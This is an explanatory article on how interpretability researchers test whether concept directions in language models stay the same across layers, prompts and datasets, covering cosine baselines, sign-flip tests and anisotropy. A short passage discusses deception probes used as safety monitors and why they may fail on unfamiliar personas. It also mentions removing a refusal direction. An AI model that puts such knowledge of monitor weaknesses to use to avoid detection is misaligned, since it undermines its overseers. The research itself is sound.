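# Measuring the stability of concept directions with cosine similarity, principal angles and representational similarity

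## What does it mean to say that a concept direction is stable?

A concept direction is a vector that interpretability researchers take to represent a concept, such as positive sentiment or truthfulness, inside a language model. The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models encode at least some concepts along straight lines in the space of their internal states. A concept direction is stable if researchers find the same vector in different parts of the model or with different sets of texts. "The same" can mean several things, and the usual measure, cosine similarity, captures only one of them.

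### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Most current language models are transformers, which then pass these vectors through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector at one token position after one layer. A text of twenty tokens run through thirty layers gives six hundred activations, each a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model's size.

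A layer does not replace the vector that comes in. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*: at each position it equals the token's initial vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

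$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where the attention part brings in information from other token positions and the feed-forward part works on each position alone.

Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, and the activations at every depth have the same number of coordinates. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concludes from this that directions at different depths "live in a shared space and are comparable". The sum makes it possible to compare them numerically, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept stays along the same line, since a later layer may add anything, including a negative copy of what an earlier layer added. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that write such negative copies.

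### From example sentences to a direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, built a sentiment direction from film reviews that all follow one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." Half of the reviews had positive words such as *incredible* and *enjoyed*, the other half negative ones such as *horrible* and *hated*. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activation at the adjective. The *mean-difference direction* is the average activation over the positive sentences minus the average over the negative ones:

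$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{negative})$$

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. If *incredible* and *wonderful* give (5, 6) and (7, 6), their mean is (6, 6). If *horrible* and *dreadful* give (2, 1) and (4, 3), their mean is (3, 2). The sentiment direction is the difference between the means, (3, 4). Subtracting cancels what the sentences share, such as topic and grammar, but keeps any differences between the two groups besides sentiment.

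A direction can also come from a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a label from an activation $h$. The probe multiplies each coordinate of $h$ by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant $b$ to get a score, $w \cdot h + b$. It predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training finds the weights that classify the examples best. The weight vector $w$ is a direction, but it may differ from the mean difference computed from the same examples.

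Researchers also use directions for *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing film review and steered with the sentiment direction. As they added increasingly negative multiples, the model's continuations became more negative but stayed largely coherent.

### Cosine similarity

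The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the procedure used on the film reviews above gives the direction (4, 3) for restaurant reviews, the dot product with the film-review direction, (3, 4), is 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

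Reversing one of the two vectors changes their cosine similarity from 0.96 to −0.96. The sign of a mean difference is meaningful because the researcher chose to subtract the negative mean from the positive one. Other methods, such as principal component analysis, leave the sign arbitrary. Principal component analysis finds the line along which activations vary most but doesn't determine which end is positive, so it makes sense to take the absolute value of the cosine similarity. For mean differences or probes, taking the absolute value can hide a complete reversal, which would make a sentiment monitor mark happy reviews as unhappy.

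Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so (8, 6) has the same cosine with (3, 4) as (4, 3) has. Whether this matters depends on how the vectors are used. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses as its example an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues computed one vector for refusal, the tendency of a model to decline a request, and used it in two ways. When the vector is added to activations, its length matters because a longer vector changes them more. When each activation's component along the vector is removed, neither the vector's length nor its sign affects the result. Two vectors with a cosine of 1 are therefore interchangeable for removal but may have quite different effects when added to steer the model.

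### What researchers compare

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies a model, a location inside that model, a feature and a dataset. A clean test of stability changes one of these and keeps the other three fixed.

| Comparison | What changes | What should stay the same |
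|---|---|---|
| Across layers | the depth of the activation | model, texts, token position, method |
| Across token positions | the token at which the activation is taken | model, texts, layer, method |
| Across prompt contexts | the instructions, persona or tone around the content | model, layer, position, underlying content |
| Across datasets | the source of the labelled examples | model, layer, position, definition of the concept |
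| Across fine-tuned versions | the model's weights, after further training | texts, layer, position, method |

Published results differ on how much concept directions change across layers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the absolute cosine between steering directions for the same concept is about 0.5 at two layers apart and close to the value for random vectors at eight. This held in all four models, which have 28 to 34 layers. The exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers apart. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 17 concepts in 29 models, reports that directions turn substantially while a concept is forming and stop turning once it has formed. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues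 found directions that were stable over a long range of layers. They trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to predict a numerical score for how strongly the model prefers one task over another. The probe directions from layers 29 to 59 all had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, while those from the early layers were close to perpendicular to them. The studies used different models, concepts and methods, so none of them establishes how concept directions behave across depth in general.

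Comparisons across token positions matter because a model can represent a concept at tokens other than the word that expresses it. Tigges and colleagues found that models also represent sentiment at commas and at neutral nouns such as "movie". When the researchers removed the sentiment direction at every position, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas caused a 36% loss.

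*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design for prompt contexts. It uses 221 invented events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. A language model wrote up each event with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. Within a pair, the event and the tone stay fixed and only the outcome differs. Averaged over events, the positive-minus-negative difference for tone or for audience had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with a sentiment direction estimated from other events.

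This near-perfect stability holds for the averages but not for single pairs of texts. The shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical pair's difference, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging had removed most of what was particular to each event and wording. Some of the difference outside the shared direction was also systematic. In Llama, steering along the part tied to tone changed the tone of the output, while the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of cases. A cosine of 0.96 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares averages or individual examples.

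When directions are compared across datasets, overlap between the datasets can also raise the cosine. Gilg and colleagues refitted their preference probe five times, each time leaving out one of five sources of tasks, and got cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original. Each refit still shared at least three quarters or so of its training tasks with the original probe, so probes fitted on entirely separate datasets could well agree less. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, several vectors from different datasets agree at cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, while the vector from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, aligns with none of them. But the study picked the layer separately for each case, and the BBH vector came from layer 3, so its low cosine with the others could be due to the change in dataset, the change in layer or both.

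The same difficulty affects a result on fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist, then tested its preference probe on the default assistant and the default assistant's probe on it. The correlations between predicted and actual preferences were −0.10 and +0.05, compared with 0.94 and 0.71 when each probe was tested in its own setting. However, the sadist's activations were collected with a sadistic persona prompt, so both the prompt and the weights had changed. With persona prompts alone, correlations were typically 0.4 to 0.7, but those results came from a different model, Gemma.

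### Three meanings of "the same direction"

The fine-tuning result contains no cosine at all. It is about predictions, and it belongs to a different sense of sameness from the one that cosine measures. Three senses are in common use:

- **Same geometry.** The two vectors point the same way. Cosine measures this from the vectors alone, with no reference to any text.
- **Same readout.** The two vectors, used as probes, give matching scores on a stated set of activations. This depends on which activations the model actually produces.
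- **Same causal effect.** Adding the two vectors to activations changes the model's output in the same way. This depends on what the remaining layers do with the change.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the last two by separating the formation of a representation (can a linear function recover the feature?) from its use (does the output change accordingly when someone alters it?). Gilg and colleagues distinguish the first two by using cosine similarity to check whether two weight vectors point the same way, and moving a probe to check whether they produce the same predictions.

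A small invented model shows how much these can differ. Each activation in it is a pair of numbers. The first is +1 if the writer of a review liked the film and −1 if not. The second is +1 if the review's words are positive and −1 if they are negative. The two numbers are always equal in sincere reviews and always have opposite signs in sarcastic ones. One later layer takes the first number as input and makes praise more likely when that number is high. Nothing else in the model uses either number. Let *p* be the direction (1, 0) and *q* the direction (0, 1). The task is to tell whether the writer liked the film.

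| Comparison | Geometry | Readout | Effect when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* on sincere reviews | different (cosine 0) | same | different: *p* makes praise likelier, *q* does nothing |
| *q* on sincere reviews and *q* on sarcastic ones | same (cosine 1) | opposite | same: none in either |
| *p* before the later layer and *p* after it | same (cosine 1) | same | different: after the layer has run, *p* does nothing |
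| *p* and (1, 1) on sarcastic reviews | partly alike (cosine 0.71) | different: (1, 1) always scores 0 | same |

So none of these kinds of sameness guarantees another. Real models can also show one kind without another, though less cleanly. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play seven personas, among them a mathematician, a slacker and a villain, and trained a preference probe for each. The average cosine between the probes' directions was only 0.09. Yet every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the overlap between the two personas' preferences would explain, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The personas therefore partly share a readout, although the low cosine would suggest that their directions are nearly unrelated.

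Their experiments also include a counterpart to *p* before and after the later layer. They copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one prompt into another that listed the same two tasks in reverse order. Copying it at layers 28 to 34 flipped the model's choice more than half the time. Copying it from layer 35 on almost never did, although probes could still recover the preference from the activations there.

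### Why the difference matters in practice

Researchers build a concept direction from labelled examples, which are rarely easy to get in the setting where they want to use the direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and averaged the activations over the stories to get a vector for each of 171 emotion words. They then applied the vectors to conversations with users and to choices between activities. Steering with "blissful" on the tokens that described an activity raised the model's preference for it by 212 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. These effects are evidence that the vectors worked outside the stories, which cosine similarity could not have shown.

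Safety monitors rely on the same kind of reuse. A developer might train a probe for deception on examples from the default assistant and then run it on a deployed model. This requires a stable readout, which Gilg and colleagues warn the probe may not have, since real deception could come from a persona very different from any in the training examples. Preventing deception by steering requires a stable effect, and a probe that predicts well can still steer poorly, even in the model it was trained on. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference probe predicted preferences slightly better than its counterpart in Gemma, but steering with it moved the model's choices by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot on ten pairs of tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) offers broader evidence from three models. For truthfulness,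 the direction that best detected true answers had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean-difference direction when both were set to disturb unrelated text equally.

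## How large must a cosine be to exceed chance?

Suppose a concept's direction at layer 10 has a cosine of 0.3 with its direction at layer 20. Whether 0.3 is large depends on the cosines between unrelated directions at those two layers. The distribution of those cosines is a *null baseline*, and it varies greatly with the definition of "unrelated".

### Two random directions

The simplest baseline treats the two directions as independent draws from an *isotropic* distribution, in which every direction is equally likely. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change a cosine, so we can rotate until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second unit vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine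 of two random directions therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, give the full density, which belongs to the Beta family:

$$f(z) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le z \le 1$$

The gamma functions in front only make the total probability 1. For large *d* the curve is almost exactly a normal distribution.

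At *d* = 4,096, a common width for language models, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions is 1/64, or 0.0156. About 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.031 and 0.031, and a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. If a study reports absolute cosines, the chance level is the average absolute cosine of random pairs, about 0.0125 here.

This baseline is exact when one of the two vectors is drawn from an isotropic distribution, whatever the other vector is. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make models forget hazardous knowledge by pushing their activations towards a target vector, and they compare concept vectors with random vectors as targets. The comparison requires that a random target not resemble a concept vector by chance, and it almost never does. The baseline is not guaranteed to hold when both vectors come from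 a model's activations.

### Searching over many pairs

Comparing 142 directions with one another gives 10,011 pairs, and the largest cosines will attract the most attention. Among 10,000 random pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically 0.06 to 0.07. A cosine of 0.05 would be surprisingly high for a pair chosen in advance, but it is well within what chance produces when the largest of 10,000 is picked out afterward.

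A bound that Dang and colleagues prove for a single pair gives a usable threshold:

$$P(|\cos| > \epsilon) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

The chance that at least one of *N* pairs exceeds ε is at most *N* times this. Setting the product to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(40N)}{d-1}}$$

In 4,096 dimensions the threshold is 0.042 for one pair, 0.079 for 10,000 and 0.092 for a million. This threshold is slightly stricter than necessary, but it remains valid when pairs share directions, as they do when someone compares every direction with every other. *N* should include every layer, token position and method the researcher tried, even if they left the results out of the paper.

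### Activations fill far fewer dimensions

These thresholds are so small that almost any two directions from a real model would pass them. The isotropic baseline assumes that activations spread equally in all 4,096 dimensions, but in practice most of their variance lies along a few directions. Two vectors confined to the same few directions will often have a high cosine even if they have nothing else in common.

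The effect is easy to calculate. Let *x* and *y* be independent draws with mean zero and covariance matrix *S*, which records how much the draws vary in each direction. The average of (*x* · *y*)² is tr(*S*²), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of each vector is tr(*S*), the total variance. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate mean squared cosine:

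$$E[\cos^2(x,y)] \approx \frac{\text{tr}(S^2)}{(\text{tr}\,S)^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component. The inverse of this fraction is the *participation ratio*, a measure of the *effective dimension*. It equals *d* when the variance is the same in every direction, which recovers the isotropic result, and 1 when all the variance lies along a single line.

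Suppose ten directions have a variance of 1 each and the remaining 4,086 share a total variance of 2.25. The total variance is 12.25, the sum of the squared variances is very close to 10, and the participation ratio is 12.25²/10, or about 15. The standard deviation of the cosine is then 1/√15, about 0.26, instead of the 0.0156 for 4,096 equally filled dimensions. With 15 equally filled dimensions, about one random pair in twenty has an absolute cosine above 0.5, and the largest cosine among 10,000 pairs is around 0.8.

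Real concept vectors can be this concentrated. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of whether models detect concepts that researchers add to their activations, built vectors for 500 words at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B. Each vector is the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about [word]", minus the average activation for 100 other words. The vectors have 5,376 coordinates, so if they were isotropic random vectors, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The cosines between pairs average 0.032 but have a standard deviation of 0.281, twenty times as large. Their mean square is about 0.080, which corresponds to an effective dimension of 12 or 13. Part of the spread is probably meaningful, since the words span 20 semantic categories and some pairs are related, but a cosine of 0.3 between two of these vectors would still not be unusual.

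The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a result. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares a concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which the concept forms, and finds an average absolute cosine of 0.285. Compared with isotropic chance, this clearly shows that the final direction retains some similarity to the initial one. But at an effective dimension of 15, unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.21, so most of the apparent similarity could be due to chance. Measuring cosines between *different* concepts at the same two layers would help determine which interpretation is right.

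### Baselines that keep more of the structure

Stronger baselines keep some of the structure of real activations and randomise the rest.

| Baseline | How to make one draw | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Top principal components | Find the *k* directions along which activations vary most and combine them with random weights | Do the directions agree more than two arbitrary ones in that subspace? |
| Covariance-matched | Draw a random vector that varies in each direction as much as the activations do | Do they agree more than uneven spread alone would produce? |
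| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and recompute the direction from the same texts | Does the agreement depend on the labels? |
| Flipped signs | Swap the two members of randomly chosen pairs and recompute the direction | Does it depend on which member of each pair has the concept? |
| Unrelated concepts | Compute a direction for another concept with the same model, layer and method | Is the agreement specific to this concept? |

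If random directions are drawn from the span of the top *k* principal components, their cosine with a fixed unit vector *v* has a standard deviation of ‖*Pv*‖/√*k*, where *Pv* is the projection of *v* onto that span. The standard deviation is at most 0.35 for *k* = 8 and 0.1 for *k* = 100, so researchers can make their test easier to pass by choosing a large *k*.

Covariance-matched draws don't require choosing a cut-off. Each draw is an isotropic random vector multiplied by the square root of the covariance matrix *S*. The mean squared cosine between these draws and a fixed direction is roughly the share of the total variance along that direction. A cosine with a direction along which activations vary a lot must therefore be larger to exceed chance, which seems right, although the baseline saturates when a few coordinates hold nearly all the variance.

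Both methods use the geometry of the activations and ignore how the direction was computed. Label shuffling and sign flipping instead involve rerunning the procedure on the actual texts. Sign flipping is the right choice for paired examples because it keeps the pairs together. Huang and colleagues used it to study retrievers, which are models that rank documents for search. For each human-written passage and its rewrite by a language model, they took the difference between the two embeddings (the vectors a retriever assigns to texts). They first compared the cosines between these differences with the isotropic range for 768 dimensions, which is ±0.108 at three standard deviations. Embeddings do not spread evenly in all directions, so the researchers then multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random, recomputed their statistics and repeated this 1,000 times.

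Recomputing the whole statistic after randomly flipping the signs also accounts for biases that are easy to overlook. One of their measures is the average cosine between each difference and the mean of all the differences in its dataset. Each difference is part of that mean, so the average is positive even with random signs, at about 1/√*n* for *n* pairs. With a baseline centred on zero, this bias would be mistaken for agreement. The sign-flipped runs contain the same bias, and the real value still exceeded theirs.

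The p-value from *B* random draws is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws at least as large as the observed value}}{B + 1}$$

With 1,000 draws, the p-value from a randomisation test cannot fall below 0.001, the value Huang and colleagues report for all three of their measures. A large search needs many more draws. If a search over 10,000 pairs keeps its overall error rate at 5% by dividing the threshold equally among them, each pair needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less, which requires at least 199,999 draws. Recording the largest cosine over all pairs in each randomised run and comparing the largest observed cosine with those maxima takes less computation.

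Directions for unrelated concepts are the most natural baseline for a claim of stability. If the sentiment direction is stable between layers 10 and 20, the layer-10 direction should have a higher cosine with the layer-20 sentiment direction than with the layer-20 directions for formality, negation and other unrelated concepts. This comparison controls for what concept directions have in common, including the effects of the prompts and the construction method. However, it depends on a judgment about which concepts are unrelated. Including near-synonyms makes the baseline too high, and using directions from a different prompt template can make it too low.

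### How much of a direction survives random labels

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that much of a concept direction often survives when the labels are randomised. They studied a mean-difference direction at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B that is meant to counteract sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They mainly tested whether steering with this direction shifts the model's preference between two answers further than steering with null directions does, on average over 128 test items.

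They drew 320 directions from each of three baselines: isotropic, the top eight principal components, and flipped signs. For each direction they chose the steering strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount, so that no direction had an advantage from being more disruptive. They fixed the tests in advance, with a significance threshold of 0.01. Afterwards they reconstructed all 960 null directions from the saved random seed and measured their cosines with the real direction.

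| Baseline | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 | Draws with a larger average effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Flipped signs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The p-values include Holm's correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. An initial run with 100 draws per baseline could not have met the significance threshold, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

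The first two standard deviations are close to what the formulas above predict. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 coordinates, and 1/√5,120 is 0.014. For eight components, the standard deviation can be at most 0.354, so a value of 0.338 implies that about 91% of the real direction's squared length lies within those eight.

The third needs a separate derivation. Let *dᵢ* be the difference between the two activations in pair *i*, let *u* be the unit vector along the average of these differences, and let *pᵢ* = *dᵢ* · *u* be the part of each difference that lies along *u*. Flipping signs at random gives the vector

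$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i d_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \pm 1$$

1. The component of *v* along *u* is the average of the *εᵢpᵢ*. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is rms(*p*)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square over pairs.
2. The length of *v* is close to rms(‖*d*‖)/√*n*, because differences with random signs mostly cancel.
3. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so √*n* drops out:

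$$\text{sd}(\cos(v,u)) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}(p_i)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

The square of *A* is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the average direction. Here *A* is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577, and the share is 37%. More pairs make the flipped average shorter but do not turn it away from the real direction. A cosine does not depend on length, and the steering test rescales every vector, so the shortening does not improve either test.

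Luo and colleagues checked the formula on 21 combinations of model, layer and set of examples, with 4,000 simulated draws each. The standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and *A* predicted them with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. All 21 combinations come from two related series of Qwen models, and the approximation should get worse when some pairs differ much more than others. The formula is easy to apply to other studies, though. In the sentiment study by Du and colleagues, the shared direction accounted for 17% to 30% of a typical pair's squared length, so flipping the signs would give cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.41 to 0.55.

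This alignment explains the near miss in the table. Among the sign-flipped directions, the steering effect rises with the cosine to the real direction (rank correlation 0.94). The four that beat the real direction are close copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

A baseline full of close copies still gives a valid test if the pairs are *exchangeable*, meaning that either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one if the concept had no real effect. In that case, the true labelling is one of many equally likely sign patterns, and it ranks in the top 1% of them one time in a hundred, however similar the resulting directions are. But the similarity limits which alternatives the test can separate from the real direction, because the real direction must score higher than slightly degraded versions of itself to pass. Failing by four draws in 320 is therefore weak evidence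 that the direction has nothing specific to do with sycophancy. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing *A* and the distribution of cosines along with the p-value.

Exchangeability is harder to establish. In the sycophancy examples, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Flipping signs reverses the word along with the concept, so even a clear pass would not have shown whether the direction was against sycophancy or for saying "No". In a later experiment with more balanced sign flips, three of four directions passed. Two of the three were for continuing English text in French, one in each of two models. None of the three still passed in a sensitivity analysis that allowed the odds of the two orientations to differ from even by 10%.

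Beating the isotropic baseline proves much less. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 null directions, those with cosines near 0 had on average 29% of the real direction's effect, those near 0.3 had 73%, and those near 0.5 had 85%. So a direction can outperform every isotropic draw even when many quite different directions work nearly as well. The three baselines differ in more than their cosines, and the figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

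### Ratios to a random baseline

Some studies report the ratio of a concept direction's effect to that of a random direction. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing the concept direction from the activations shrank the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction shrank it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two was 2,552.

The paper warns against reading this number as an effect size. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages 1/*d*, so removing a random direction removes a share of the separation on the order of 1/*d*. The ratio is therefore roughly the concept's own effect multiplied by *d*. The same 66.3% reduction gives a ratio of about 340 in a model with 512 coordinates and about 3,400 in one with 5,120. In the paper's data, the ratio grows almost exactly in proportion to width,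 with a slope of 1.015 on logarithmic axes.

Expressing a cosine in isotropic standard deviations also makes it depend on the number of dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is about 7 standard deviations above chance in 512 dimensions and about 21 in 5,120, although the angle is the same. Counting how many random draws the real direction beats avoids this dependence. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the real direction beat all ten random draws in each of 472 combinations of concept and model, but with only ten draws, the p-value for a single combination cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

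## Can a few large coordinates produce a high cosine?

Activations in many language models are *anisotropic*, meaning that they spread unevenly over directions, often so unevenly that activations from unrelated texts have a high cosine. This can happen because all activations share a large mean, or because a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. Computing a concept direction as the difference between two class means removes the shared mean, but it may leave the large coordinates in place.

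### A mean that all activations share

An activation can be written as *m* + *e*, where *m* is the mean over all texts and *e* is the deviation from it. When two activations are unrelated, their deviations contribute nothing to the dot product on average, which leaves ‖*m*‖². The average squared length is ‖*m*‖² + tr(*S*), where tr(*S*) is the total variance. The average cosine is therefore roughly

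$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \text{tr}(S)}$$

If ‖*m*‖² is three times the total variance, unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.75. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 0.75 for random pairs of activations from the same modality in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. Pairs of one text and one image activation still average 0.65.

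*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the average cosine of random pairs a common measure of anisotropy. In GPT-2, random words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh subtracted this average from other similarities, which can reverse a conclusion. For example, a cosine of 0.95 between a word's activations in two contexts suggests that context matters little, unless random words average 0.99. In that case, the word's two activations are less alike than those of two random words are on average.

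Mean-difference directions don't need to be corrected for a shared mean. If the class means are *m* + *a* and *m* + *b*, their difference is *a* − *b*, whatever *m* is. Zeng and colleagues computed happy-minus-sad vectors separately from texts and from images, and the two had a cosine of 0.47. The shared mean can't explain this similarity because it cancels within each modality, but a few large coordinates could. The study's random baseline of ±0.03 doesn't rule out that explanation, because it is about what isotropic vectors give in 4,096 dimensions.

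### One coordinate that outweighs the rest

The directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, since their dot product is 9 and both have length √10. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. More generally, if two directions share a coordinate of size *a* and their other parts are orthogonal with length 1, their cosine is *a*²/(*a*² + 1), which is 0.5 for *a* = 1 and 0.99 for *a* = 10. A large coordinate can also make the cosine low when the other coordinates agree. For example, (3, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0) are identical apart from the first coordinate, but their cosine is −0.8.

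A coordinate of size 3 can easily remain after the class means are subtracted. Suppose one coordinate is 300 at full stops and about 0 at all other tokens. If 3% of the positive activations and 2% of the negative ones come from full stops, the class means on that coordinate are 9 and 6, and the difference is 3. Two unrelated concepts will share this coordinate if their example texts have the same slight imbalance in punctuation. Random error can also produce a large shared coordinate, because the error in a mean is largest where the activations vary most. If one coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in each class, it also accounts for 59% of the expected squared error in the difference between their means.

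Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, introduced a simple way to find such coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In the example above, the terms are 0.9, 0 and 0. They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 coordinates each. They then removed the three coordinates with the largest average terms, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

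| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | Variation explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Word2Vec (not a transformer) | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 99% |

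Removing five coordinates brought the average cosine down to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates *rogue dimensions*; other researchers call them *outlier dimensions*.

The last column matters more for concept directions than the average cosine does. A coordinate with a large, constant value adds about the same amount to every cosine, and it cancels when we subtract one class mean from another. A coordinate with a mean of zero and a very large variance leaves the average cosine near zero, but it largely determines which pairs look similar, and it may not cancel. An average cosine near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that cosines reflect more than a few coordinates. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out that many claims about isotropy in language models rest on that average. In the last layer of GPT-2, the top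 coordinate mostly adds a constant. It supplies 76% of the average cosine, but removing it alone preserves 82% of the variation in cosines.

Large coordinates are a particular problem for claims of stability across layers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these coordinates tend to keep the same index from layer to layer, which the residual stream makes possible. A concept's directions at layers 10 and 20 could therefore have a high cosine because one coordinate is large in both, even if all the others have changed. Comparisons across token positions have a related problem, because the rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of activations at the first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 at other positions.

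### Is anisotropy inevitable in transformers?

An early explanation for anisotropy was that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in one direction, which gives all activations a common drift. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which should suffer much less from rare tokens. These models were also anisotropic, as were all the speech models and most of the vision transformers in the study. They then looked for a cause in self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer brings in information from other tokens. Adding a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block made its attention sharper (more concentrated on a few tokens). During the training of BERT, the average vectors that determine attention drifted along shared lines while attention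 sharpened.

This is evidence of a link, but Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. One of their vision transformers, MiT, was close to isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a clearer counterexample in the large Pythia language models, whose embedding spaces are isotropic. They attribute this to the final layer normalisation, a rescaling step that training had tuned towards isotropy.

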